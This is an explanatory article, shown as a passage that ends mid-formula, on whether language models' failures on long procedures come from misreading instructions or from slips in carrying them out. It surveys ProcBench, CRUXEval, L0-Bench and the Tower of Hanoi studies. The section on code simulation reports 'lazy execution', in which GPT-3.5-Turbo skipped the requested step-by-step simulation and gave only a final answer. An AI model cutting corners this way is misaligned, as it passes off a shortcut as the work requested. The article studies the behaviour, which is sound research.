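# Instruction Following or Execution? Why Language Models Fail Long Step-by-Step Procedures, and How Benchmarks Try to Tell

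## Two explanations for the same failure

A large language model generates text one word piece at a time, having learned from a vast body of writing which pieces tend to come next. People use these models to answer questions, write code, and carry out procedures, such as applying a refund policy with exceptions or doing a calculation that covers every row of a table. Models that handle each step easily can still return a wrong result when the procedure is long. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with known answers) to study this failure, but the researchers disagree about what the wrong results mean.

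Here is a small procedure of the kind these benchmarks use.

1. Set a counter to 0.
2. Take the next number in the list, starting from the left.
3. If the number is greater than 5, add 1 to the counter.
4. If any numbers remain, go back to step 2.
5. Multiply the counter by 10.
6. Report the result.

For the list 4, 7, 2, 9, 5, 8, the right answer is 30, because three of the numbers exceed 5. Suppose a model returns 40. It may have read "greater than 5" as "5 or more" and applied that wrong rule without error. Or it may have understood the rule but added 1 twice for the 9. These mistakes need different fixes, since clearer wording might correct a misreading but would do little for a counting error.

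A *procedure* is a fully specified sequence of steps, including any conditions and loops, that leaves the model nothing to plan. Its *state* is what the model must carry from one step to the next, such as the counter and the position in the list in the example. *Execution* is carrying out steps that are already known, including lookups, arithmetic and updates to the state. *Instruction following* is understanding what the instructions require and acting on it. Execution and instruction following are hard to separate mostly because acting on a procedure looks very much like executing it.

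### What researchers call the failure

In its widest sense, "instruction following" includes executing the instructions correctly. *ProcBench* (Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simple text and number manipulations, defines "instruction followability" as the ability to follow and execute specific instructions. It treats this ability as a special form of reasoning in which the path to the goal is already given. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "instruction following" in much the same way. Models read a description of a computer function and simulate every step in prose. A model has followed the instruction only if it returns both the right output and the right values of the *state trackers*, counters that the researchers add to the procedure to check the steps the model took.

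Zhang and colleagues remove inputs that would be too laborious to work through, then attribute the remaining failures to weak instruction following. They sort these failures into five overlapping types, which include misinterpreting the instruction, losing track of a variable, and running a loop the wrong number of times. They therefore use "instruction following" to mean the entire ability, even though only the first of these types is close to a failure to follow instructions in the everyday sense.

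Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, would call the lost count a failure of execution. They divide a task into planning (deciding which steps to take, and in what order), knowledge (information about the steps and how to combine them) and execution (carrying the steps out). Their experiments give the model the plan and the knowledge, so they can attribute the remaining errors to execution. They consider compliance with instructions mainly as a matter of format, checking whether the model put a valid whole number between the markers reserved for the answer. They count format failures separately, but still score a badly formatted reply as wrong. The rate of format failures was low overall, around 0.1, except for Qwen3-8B, which tended to write the whole sum between the markers (such as 39 + 51 = 90) when the instructions allowed only the result. This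 is the reverse of the lost count, because the arithmetic can be right even though the model breaks an instruction.

Some researchers use both vocabularies. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), for example, is subtitled *A Diagnostic Study of Procedural Execution in Language Models*. One of its measures compares the number of steps a model writes out with the number the procedure requires. A model can do well on this measure and still get the steps wrong. Of the outputs that the measure counted as exact, only 36.9 percent had every step correct.

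### Whether the model is attempting the task at all

Instruction following has a narrower meaning in work on reasoning. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) treats it as a condition that must hold before anyone can learn much from a reasoning test. The paper is about *base models*, which have learned only to continue text. Developers turn a base model into an *instruct model* by training it further, typically on pairs of instructions and successful responses.

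A base model may continue an exam question with a wrong answer because textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A grader who extracts the letter "C" from such a continuation and marks it as an error assumes that the model was trying to answer correctly.

Chan and colleagues support the argument with an experiment in logic. One prompt is "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and its natural completion, that Sam made dinner, is valid. A second prompt replaces the middle sentence with "Sam made dinner", and the matching completion, that Ann had lunch, does not follow. Both completions can be produced by choosing the name that has appeared only once and copying the words that came after it. The researchers gave 7,600 prompts of each form to 13 base models, and most of the models completed most prompts of both forms according to this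 pattern. Someone who had tried only one form might have credited the models with logic or diagnosed a fallacy, depending on whether that form was valid.

A *confound* is a second cause that could produce the same score as the cause under study. Chan and colleagues call this one the "instruction-following confound". They treat training a model to follow instructions as a way to control for the confound as well as to raise scores, though they do not claim that it is a guarantee. Showing a base model a few worked examples in the prompt may not do the same job, because the model may copy the format of the examples or the distribution of their answers.

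One objection is that the line between base and instruct models is blurred, since developers often mix instruction data into early training. Chan and colleagues accept this but reply that early training data does not deliberately exclude faulty reasoning, whereas developers select the later data for success. They also accept that a base model's scores often predict its performance after further training. It is still hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better reasoning and how much from the model starting to follow the prompt.

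This control is only a partial check for procedures. An instruct model that returns 40 has very probably attempted the task, but it may have used the wrong rule.

### Can a test separate them?

There is a serious argument that following a procedure and executing it are the same thing. Step 3 requires the model to add 1 when the number is greater than 5, and complying with it consists only of adding 1 at the right moments. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an instruction to keep asking the user for clarification until the request is clear. A model can follow that instruction only by running the loop. On this view, a model that miscounts has failed to do what the instructions require, and there is no separate question of whether it followed them.

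The model's written work does not always show which explanation is right. Suppose the model writes down the counter after every number, and the extra 1 appears at the 5. Either a misreading or a chance slip on that number would put it there.

The argument that the two explanations can be told apart relies on repeated tests. If a model runs the procedure on twenty lists that each contain several 5s, a wrong rule will cause errors only at the 5s, while slips will cause scattered errors and leave many of the 5s correct. Researchers can also test the parts separately, by asking the model whether 5 is greater than 5 or what 3 plus 1 is. If rewording step 3 removes the errors, the wording was probably at fault. If the errors disappear when a separate program keeps the count, the model more likely had trouble keeping track of the state.

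The sceptics seem to be right about any single answer, though their opponents seem to be right that a pattern over many answers is informative. But the argument from repetition holds only if the model's interpretation of the rule stays fixed during a run. A model might apply "greater than 5" correctly to eighty numbers, then drift into applying "5 or more" as its output grows and the instruction falls further back. It is not obvious whether that is a misreading or a slip, and researchers who report a score for either one have to decide, openly or otherwise, how to count such cases.

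### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as openness to experience. They call such a thing a *construct*. A test's *construct validity* is the degree to which it measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2 percent defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8 percent of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4 percent of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark was valid. The reviewers recommend that a benchmark measure only the phenomenon it targets. They warn that instruction following, a general ability, can distort a test of something else, and that 21.1 percent of the benchmarks require specific output formats, which can be hard for models in themselves. They suggest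 testing such skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake is not counted as a failure at the task.

In a benchmark of instruction following, counting and arithmetic are instead the side skills that might distort the measurement. One research group may therefore want to measure a wrong answer that another would treat as noise. The remedy only partly carries over, because a model may count well and apply a rule well but still fail when it has to do both for a long time.

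Existing instruction-following tests do little to separate these two explanations. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, examined several of them, including IFEval, which mostly checks rules of form such as length or the presence of a keyword. A dummy program that prints the same string of letters for every instruction scored 17.55 on IFEval, while GPT-2, a very old language model, scored 19.72. Zhou and Shbita also conclude that current tests of complex instructions offer few ways to distinguish misinterpreted intent from missing knowledge or from errors that compound.

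Psychologists check validity partly by looking at correlations. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains this with mathematics benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other, which is called *convergent validity*. The two should also correlate more with each other than either does with a history quiz, which is called *discriminant validity*. Without discriminant validity, we can't tell whether the tests measure mathematics or a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

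The simplest formal version treats a model's scores as a mixture of hidden abilities plus error:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of scores, f is the list of hidden abilities, e is the error, and L is a table of each ability's weight in each test. If two tests of instruction following are valid, the ability to follow instructions should have a positive weight in both, and a smaller weight in a test of plain addition than in either of them.

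This is hard to check in language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. All the scores rise together, so size can look like an ability in a statistical analysis. Kearns describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac in which one general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance in benchmark results.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Among tests of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same concept did. Benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the scoring method, sometimes produced more similar rankings than benchmarks that shared a concept. Two procedure benchmarks might therefore rank models alike merely because both require long answers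 in an exact format.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that researchers state in advance which abilities should correlate. Reasoning, for instance, should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. One would expect understanding a procedure and executing it to correlate to some degree, even if they have different causes, because training that improves one probably improves the other. Correlations alone are therefore unlikely to show which of the two explains a failure. An experiment that varies one factor and holds the others constant has a better chance, and the easiest factor to vary is the length of the input.

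### What happens as the input grows

Keep the six steps above exactly as they are and lengthen the list from six numbers to six hundred. The instructions are no harder to understand. If misreading is the whole problem, length should matter only because a longer list is more likely to contain the case that exposes the mistake. Suppose a model misreads step 3 in a fifth of its runs, makes no other errors, and meets a 5 at one position in ten. The share of correct runs on a list of n numbers is then

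0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ

which comes to about 87 percent for ten numbers and 80 percent for fifty. After that it stays at 80 percent however long the list becomes. The errors, when they occur, all fall on the 5s.

If the model instead makes slips in execution, the share of flawless runs should keep falling towards zero as numbers are added, because each one is another chance to lose count. The errors should also turn up at any point in the run.

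Real results can partly support both explanations. Fujisawa and colleagues found that o1-preview, the strongest model in their comparison, failed at the first step in nearly the same share of problems regardless of the procedure's length, while its accuracy on the whole procedure declined with length. Misreading the instructions would produce that constant share, though a model can also make an execution error at the first step.

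### The arithmetic of compounding

Sinha and colleagues make the execution explanation precise with three measures. *Step accuracy* is the share of single steps that a model does correctly given its own previous state, even if that state was wrong. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs with no mistake up to a given step. *Horizon length* is the number of steps at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50 percent.

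If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets two in a row right with probability p × p, and t in a row with probability

task accuracy = pᵗ

To find the horizon H for a success rate s, set p to the power H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. With p = 0.99, task accuracy after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and the 50 percent horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or 69 steps. With p = 0.999 the figures are about 90 percent and 693 steps.

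| Step accuracy | Flawless runs, 10 steps | Flawless runs, 100 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | under 0.01% | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50 percent horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors lasts about ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests of short tasks understate progress, because an improvement from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy looks trivial on a single question. The same arithmetic means that a model can understand a procedure completely, get 99 percent of steps right, and still fail nearly two thirds of its 100-step runs. Someone who saw only the final score might well conclude that the model cannot follow instructions.

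*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to agents, which are models that work through a task over many actions. Ord measured a task's length by the time a human would need to do it, and compared a constant risk of failure per minute to radioactive decay. If the risk is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The step formula gives the same ratio. At p = 0.99, task accuracy drops below 80 percent at step 23 and below 50 percent at step 69.

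The formula makes two assumptions. First, errors are independent and equally likely at every step, so a mistake at step 39 doesn't make one at step 40 more likely. Second, the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the first. Self-correction would make the results better than the formula predicts. Luck would have the same effect if a test checks only the final answer, since a model that counts one number twice and skips another still reports 30.

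A curve of success against length cannot by itself confirm the first assumption. If half the tasks in a benchmark have a step accuracy of 0.9 and the other half 0.999, the average error rate at the first step is about 5 percent. By step 51, nearly all runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the error rate among the surviving runs is about 0.15 percent. The model seems to become more reliable as it goes along, although its step accuracy on each task has stayed the same.

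Zhao (2026) makes this point more generally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because later analyses found that the risk of failure appears to decline as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant rate, can produce the same apparent decline.

Zhao also tested directly whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered the average accuracy on the steps both versions shared. The shared steps came first, so errors in the extra steps could not have caused the drop. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of it, about half on one of the models. These results suggest that a short trial, the obvious way to check that a model has understood the rules, overestimates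 p for the long run.

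## ProcBench and code-execution tests: making every step easy

A model may fail a long procedure because some of the steps are too hard for it, even if it understood the instructions. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this in *LogicIF* by removing the inputs that would take too much work. Researchers can instead build a procedure of any length from operations simple enough that the model should be able to do each one, such as deleting a letter or adding two small numbers. If every step really is easy for the model, the difficulty of a step can't explain a failure. But the steps may be harder for the model than they seem.

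### Twenty-three small tasks

ProcBench consists of 23 tasks of this kind. Fujisawa and colleagues chose tasks that require no search for a method and almost no knowledge beyond basic English, alphabetical order and the meaning of numerals. Each step changes a string of characters, a list or a whole number. In one task the model moves an "x" left and right along a row of dashes, and in another it sorts a string by swapping characters. Every problem combines a fixed explanation of the procedure with a generated question, and the program that generates the question also computes the correct state after every step. Each task has ten problems at every length from 2 to 25 steps, which makes 240 per task and 5,520 in all.

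In one problem from the DeleteChar task, the model receives the string "hchouumkd" and the letters c, u, h, k, d, o, h, m. It must remove the letters one at a time, in that order, and write down the string after each removal.

1. Remove c: hhouumkd
2. Remove u: hhoumkd
3. Remove h: houmkd
4. Remove k: houmd
5. Remove d: houm
6. Remove o: hum
7. Remove h: um
8. Remove m: u

Suppose a model gets the first five strings right, then removes the h before the o. Its sixth string is "oum" instead of "hum", but its seventh is "um" and its final answer is "u", both correct. Fujisawa and colleagues' main score gives partial credit for such a run:

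prefix accuracy = k / max(N, M)

Here k is the number of correct states before the first mistake, N is the number of steps the problem requires, and M is the number of states the model wrote. This run scores 5/8, or 0.625. Dividing by the larger of N and M penalises a model for adding steps as well as for leaving them out. A stricter score, *sequential match*, is 1 if every state is right and 0 otherwise, so this run gets 0. A third score, *final match*, depends only on the last state, so this run gets 1.

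### What the scores suggest

Fujisawa and colleagues tested seven models from 2024. The two best were o1-preview and o1-mini, early OpenAI models that generate reasoning before they answer. The table gives the percentage of problems in which every state was right.

| Model | Short (2–6 steps) | Medium (7–16) | Long (17–25) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 65.6 | 56.3 | 33.3 | 49.6 |
| o1-mini | 72.2 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 43.2 |
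| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 28.5 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.5 | 22.1 | 11.5 | 23.0 |

There seem to be no published ProcBench scores for later models, so we can infer little about current ability from these numbers, but they are still useful for thinking about the method.

Many of o1-preview's failures on short problems probably came from something that doesn't build up with length. The short problems average four steps, so if the model's errors were independent slips, its score on them would imply an accuracy of about 0.90 per step. At that rate it would score about 11 percent (0.90²¹) on the long problems, which average 21 steps, but it scored 33.3 percent. The same calculation for o1-mini gives 18 percent, not far from its actual 21.4 percent. Slips alone also make it hard to explain why o1-preview did worse than o1-mini on short problems but better on long ones.

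Misreading is one possible explanation. Another is the scoring, because GPT-4o converted every answer into a standard format before it was scored, and Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that the results partly reflect this conversion. The 23 tasks also differ in difficulty, so a mixture of the kind Zhao described could produce the same pattern.

Sort was one of the hardest tasks for many models, perhaps partly because of its wording. For each letter of the alphabet in turn, the model must "search for the alphabet in the string from left to right", swap any match into the current position, and move that position along by one. With the string "baa", the first swap gives "aba", and the current position moves to the second letter. A literal search from the left then finds the "a" at the front again and swaps it with the "b", which undoes the first swap.

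The search was evidently supposed to start at the current position, and most readers would infer this from the goal. But that means the procedure requires an inference, and a model that follows it literally loses marks. Fujisawa and colleagues looked for faulty problems by counting those on which every model had a prefix accuracy of zero, and found only 91. That check would miss this fault, because a model that follows the instruction literally still gets the first string right. We can't tell from the scores how many models did this.

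### Predicting what a program does

Code avoids this kind of loose wording. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can predict what a short Python function returns for a given input. Its 800 functions are 3 to 13 lines long. One of them strips every "a" from the right-hand end of a string, then every "e". If the input is "xxxxaaee", the first step changes nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx". Overall, it predicted 63 percent of outputs correctly, or 81 percent when prompted to reason step by step.

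GPT-4's answer, "xxxx", is what the function would return if its two instructions were swapped. The program is clear, but GPT-4 could have given this answer either because it misread the order or because it read the order correctly and lost track of how the string ended.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024) includes a similar test on code that people wrote. It collected about 2,000 correct solutions to exercises on the website LeetCode and kept 479 samples from 85 exercises. Like CRUXEval, this test scores only the final output.

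*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to write the whole *trace*, a record of each line as it runs and the new value of any variable it changes. The benchmark generates random programs from a grammar, a set of rules for combining simple instructions. The model sees the program, four example traces of the same program on other inputs, and a new input.

A fourth line of work began with *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (2024), which tested models on programs ranging from plain sequences of instructions to nested loops and sorting algorithms. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) extended this work by pairing tasks in code with tasks in prose.

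### How the researchers screened the programs

| Test | Length of program | Running time | Arithmetic | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, by Gu and colleagues | 75–300 characters | At most 2 seconds | No decimals, true division or exponentials; in other whole-number operations, at least one number is 3 or less | In string and list operations, at least one item has length 3 or less |
| Execution task in *LiveCodeBench* | 100–500 characters | At most 2 seconds and roughly 1,000 basic Python operations | Same as CRUXEval | Same as CRUXEval |
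| L0-Bench, by Sun and colleagues | At most 50 lines, no nesting | Loop counters stop below 100 | Only +, −, "equal" and "not equal"; inputs up to 10 | Lists start with 5–10 items |
| Straight-line programs, by La Malfa and colleagues | 10–50 instructions | No loops | Addition, subtraction and assignment | A fixed number of variables, such as five |

Gu and colleagues wanted to avoid testing arithmetic and aimed for problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without extra memory. They had a model write about 102,000 candidate functions and, like Zhang and colleagues, filtered out the unsuitable ones. *LiveCodeBench* uses nearly the same filter, followed by a manual check of the remaining programs. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024) also screens out long programs and complex arithmetic, on the grounds that it was too early to expect a model to follow arbitrary Python.

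Other tests chose their operations based on what models could already do. Sun and colleagues left out multiplication, remainders and "less than" because many models could not perform them reliably. La Malfa and colleagues dropped the logical operations "and" and "or" for the same reason. This is sensible if the aim is to study length, but it means that what counts as "easy" depends on the models of the time.

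The number of steps a program runs can overstate how hard its output is to predict. One program that *LiveCodeBench* rejected builds a table of the prime numbers up to about a million, then looks for pairs of primes that add up to 2. A computer needs millions of operations to run it, but a person can give the right answer without running anything, because the smallest prime is 2 and so no such pairs exist.

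Models sometimes take shortcuts of this sort too. When La Malfa and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to simulate sorting algorithms, it wrote much less for lists of 40 numbers than for shorter ones. It stopped simulating and gave the sorted list, often correctly, which the researchers call "lazy execution". When they made small changes to familiar algorithms, such as turning a sort from ascending to descending order, accuracy fell sharply. A test that scores only the final answer would give full marks to a lazy run with a correct answer, while scoring each step would reveal that the model had disregarded the instruction to simulate.

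### When the runs get longer

Sun and colleagues sorted their programs into four groups by the length of the correct trace. These are the percentages of traces without errors. "With thinking" means that the model wrote text to work through the problem before it answered.

| Model | 13 steps on average | 80 steps | 164 steps | 246 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 98.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 87.8 |
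| o1 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| o3-mini | 98.8 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 |

If GPT-4o made errors at the same rate per step as it did on 13-step traces, it would complete under 6 percent of 246-step traces without a mistake, but it completed 69 percent. The programs have at most 50 lines, so a 246-step trace must repeat the same loop many times, and a repeated step may be easier than a new one. Long traces therefore differ from short ones in repetition as well as length.

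The drop for o3-mini has a more specific explanation. Sun and colleagues found that o3-mini and GPT-4o often skipped a line, typically the final check of a loop's condition. That check changes no variable, so a model can leave it out and still have the right state. The worked traces in the prompt include the line, so omitting it looks more like a failure to follow the required format than a failure to compute. Some of the apparent effect of length may come from longer traces containing more loops.

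QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, got 86.6 percent of traces right over all four groups with thinking on and 23.3 percent when the researchers bypassed its thinking. The trace already records every change of state, so thinking must do more than give the model somewhere to write the values down. Sun and colleagues also point to self-correction. But Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 50.4 percent, so bypassing the thinking probably disrupted QwQ-32B in other ways, which makes the size of the drop hard to interpret.

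Newer models can handle much harder programs. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) drops the limits on arithmetic and uses 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to difficult contest problems. Each program has one input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer one. In one program, a loop runs 5 times on the first input and 1,002 times on the second. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with a high level of thinking, predicted the final output correctly in 93.0 percent of the shorter runs and 77.0 percent of the longer ones. It gave the correct values of several variables at a chosen point inside a loop in 65.5 percent of cases. With thinking at its minimum, the three figures were 46.2, 32.9 and 7.8 percent.

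Across all models and settings, there were 2,397 pairs of answers, each comparing a shorter and a longer run of the same Python program. In 528 pairs, the answer was right for the shorter run and wrong for the longer one, while in 147 pairs the reverse was true. Misreading may still explain some of the errors on longer runs, even though the program's text was identical in each pair, because a longer input can send the program through lines that the shorter one never reaches. The longer runs may also involve larger numbers and answers. The paper states that the gap does not isolate the effect of length.

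### Code or prose

Sun and colleagues chose code because it removes the ambiguity of ordinary language. Wording is therefore a less likely cause of failure on their benchmark than on ProcBench's Sort. Even so, models sometimes misinterpreted conditions as simple as `if x != 0:` ("if x is not 0") in preliminary tests. Sun and colleagues changed the grammar so that a program first evaluates the condition, stores the result, and then acts on it.

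They also varied the number of worked traces in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B got 49.1 percent of the 13-step programs right with two traces and 75.5 percent with 32. Slips have little chance to build up over 13 steps, so many of the errors with two traces probably came from misunderstanding the task or the output format. On the 246-step programs, accuracy rose from 28.0 percent with two traces to 38.6 percent with eight, then fell to 23.4 percent with 32, apparently because the prompt had grown too long, at about 100,000 tokens (word pieces).

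Models can also follow algorithms written in prose. *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2024) tested three models on 30 algorithms described in ordinary language and concluded that GPT-4 could run them effectively. La Malfa and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prose and code, using five pairs of tasks. In one pair, the prose version describes people exchanging goods and asks how many items one of them has at the end, while the code version adds to and subtracts from variables. GPT-4 did better on the prose, and GPT-4o did better on the code, with a gap on the longer problems. In another pair, which involves repeated calculations, scores were lower for the prose, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to the noise in natural language.

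Models do not do better on code throughout, which suggests that ambiguous wording did not cause most of the failures. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the paired tasks are not quite the same procedure. When one person sells something to another, a reader of the prose must infer that two counts change, whereas the code gives each change as a separate instruction. GPT-4o's errors on the prose included updating only one side of an exchange and failing to set a seller's count to zero. Either could be a misunderstanding of the instructions or a mistake in carrying them out. In the sorting pair, the model must find, for example, the third-heaviest object from prose that gives no method, while the code spells out a sorting algorithm.

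*LiveCodeBench* offers a looser comparison, since it also tests models on predicting outputs from a description of the problem in words. Scores on this task and on code execution had a correlation of 0.96, but every pair of tasks in the benchmark had a correlation above 0.88, so the figure may have little to do with whether the instructions are in words or code. A better test would give models the same complete procedure in words and in code, with the same inputs, and score every step.

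### What easy steps leave open

These tests use easy steps to rule out a lack of skill at any one step as the cause of failure. To check that the steps are easy for the model, researchers need a *single-step control*, which tests each operation by itself. Deleting a letter is trivial for people, but it may not be easy for a model, which processes text as word pieces that may contain several letters.

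Sun and colleagues ran something close to such a control, using very short programs that each contain one kind of operation. GPT-4o made almost no mistakes in adding and subtracting small numbers. Removing the last item of a list was harder for other models. Qwen2.5-32B completed an average of 4.6 out of 5.3 steps before its first error when the lists had 5 to 10 items, but only 3.3 out of 5.4 when they had 50 to 55. The instruction is the same in both cases, but the model has to write out the whole list again at each step, which with long lists means copying dozens of items. Even in their main benchmark, where the lists start short, models repeated or dropped items while copying.

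La Malfa and colleagues similarly compared programs of 1, 10 and 30 instructions of a single type. Sinha and colleagues use single-operation controls in their running-sum test. ProcBench, CRUXEval and the execution task in *LiveCodeBench* have no separate control of this kind, although ProcBench's two-step problems come close. With a control, researchers could estimate how often each step should succeed and use that to predict the result of a long run. If the model did worse than predicted, that would suggest a problem with length, memory or copying. Without a control, researchers can't separate these problems from errors on individual steps. The 2026 study of real programs acknowledges that its wrong answers could come from arithmetic, misreading the input, copying or a limit on how much the model could write.

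None of these tests reports a human baseline either. Fujisawa and colleagues call their tasks trivial for humans, and Gu and colleagues believe that a computer science graduate could solve theirs. Testing people would help to separate the two explanations. If careful people with pencil and paper disagreed about the second swap in a Sort problem, the instructions would be at fault. If they agreed on every rule but still miscopied a list around the two-hundredth step, we would have little reason to conclude that a model making the same mistake had misunderstood its instructions.

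## Tower of Hanoi: output limits, early stopping and a supplied algorithm

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Each move is simple and a short algorithm solves the puzzle for any number of disks, so it has much in common with the easy-step tasks in ProcBench. The main difference is that each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

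To move n disks from the first peg to the third:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the middle peg to the third.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one fewer disk, so the player applies the same three steps to each, and so on down to a single disk. Programmers call an algorithm that uses itself in this way *recursive*. For three disks, numbered from 1 (the smallest), it gives seven moves: disk 1 to the third peg, 2 to the middle, 1 to the middle, 3 to the third, 1 to the first, 2 to the third, 1 to the third.

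If T(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks and 32,767 with 15. As *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) explains, the player has to move all the smaller disks off the largest one before moving it, then put them back on top.

### Where accuracy collapsed

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test models that write out their thinking before they answer. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with counterparts that answer without thinking, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek model. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the number of disks at which they failed is a poor guide to what current models can do.

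The prompt gave the rules and asked for the complete list of moves. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens in one reply, which was their *output limit*. The researchers analysed 25 replies per model at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked the moves in order. A list could be longer than the shortest solution, but a single illegal move made it a failure.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. The thinking models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy was near zero at nine. The amount of thinking rose with the number of disks until accuracy was close to collapsing, then fell, even though most replies were well below the output limit. This drop in thinking was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues suggest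 that it reflects a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

R1's scores can be explained without the sudden loss of ability that "collapse" suggests. If R1 made independent errors at a constant rate, its eight-disk score would imply an accuracy of about 99.3 percent per move. At that rate it would solve 81 percent of five-disk puzzles, 43 percent of seven-disk puzzles and 3 percent of nine-disk puzzles, which is less than one success in 25 attempts. The curve drops steeply mainly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

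Some results fit a constant error rate less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves of a ten-disk puzzle but made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks. A few runs could differ that much by chance. If the difference holds on average, the larger puzzle was harder from the start. Zhao similarly found that models did worse on the same early steps when the whole task was longer.

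Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness caused the failures. Models normally pick each token partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. With the temperature at zero, R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice is probably not the main cause. This doesn't rule out slips in execution, because the most probable token can still be wrong.

### Supplying the algorithm

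In the experiment most relevant to following procedures, Shojaee and colleagues added the recursive algorithm to the prompt as *pseudocode*, an informal version of computer code. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same number of disks. They had expected an improvement because finding a solution should take much more computation than executing one.

This is good evidence that the models did not fail for lack of a plan. It is weaker evidence of what caused the failures, because the models very likely knew the algorithm already. In one of the thinking traces that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude recites the recursive method for a two-disk puzzle without any pseudocode in the prompt. Supplying an algorithm that a model already knows should make little difference, whatever causes its later errors.

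Shojaee and colleagues reply to this objection with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping describes a search that tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. With four checkers of each colour, the shortest solution has 24 moves, and a model executing the search by hand could explore many dead ends before finding it. Executing this procedure may well be harder than spotting the pattern, so the result doesn't show that models fail when given the steps.

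The prompt also made the pseudocode optional, with the wording "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad". A model that ignored it and solved the puzzle in its own way would still have followed the instructions. We also can't tell from a correct list of moves whether the model used the pseudocode, because the shortest solution is the same whichever method produces it.

The recursive algorithm is also awkward to run by hand because the state includes both the positions of the disks and a stack of unfinished tasks, such as "after this, move disk 6, then bring the five smaller disks back". With eight disks, that stack can be several levels deep. A different rule for the same puzzle needs no stack.

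### Whether the answer could fit

The best-known reply to Shojaee and colleagues was a short comment by Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the model Claude Opus. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen later called it a joke full of mistakes. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire", but also notes that the comment identified real problems. Its arguments are worth checking one by one, whatever Lawsen intended.

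One argument was that the list of moves would not fit within the output limit. The original version assumed that a model would write out the whole list again at every step of its thinking, so that the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves:

tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ)²

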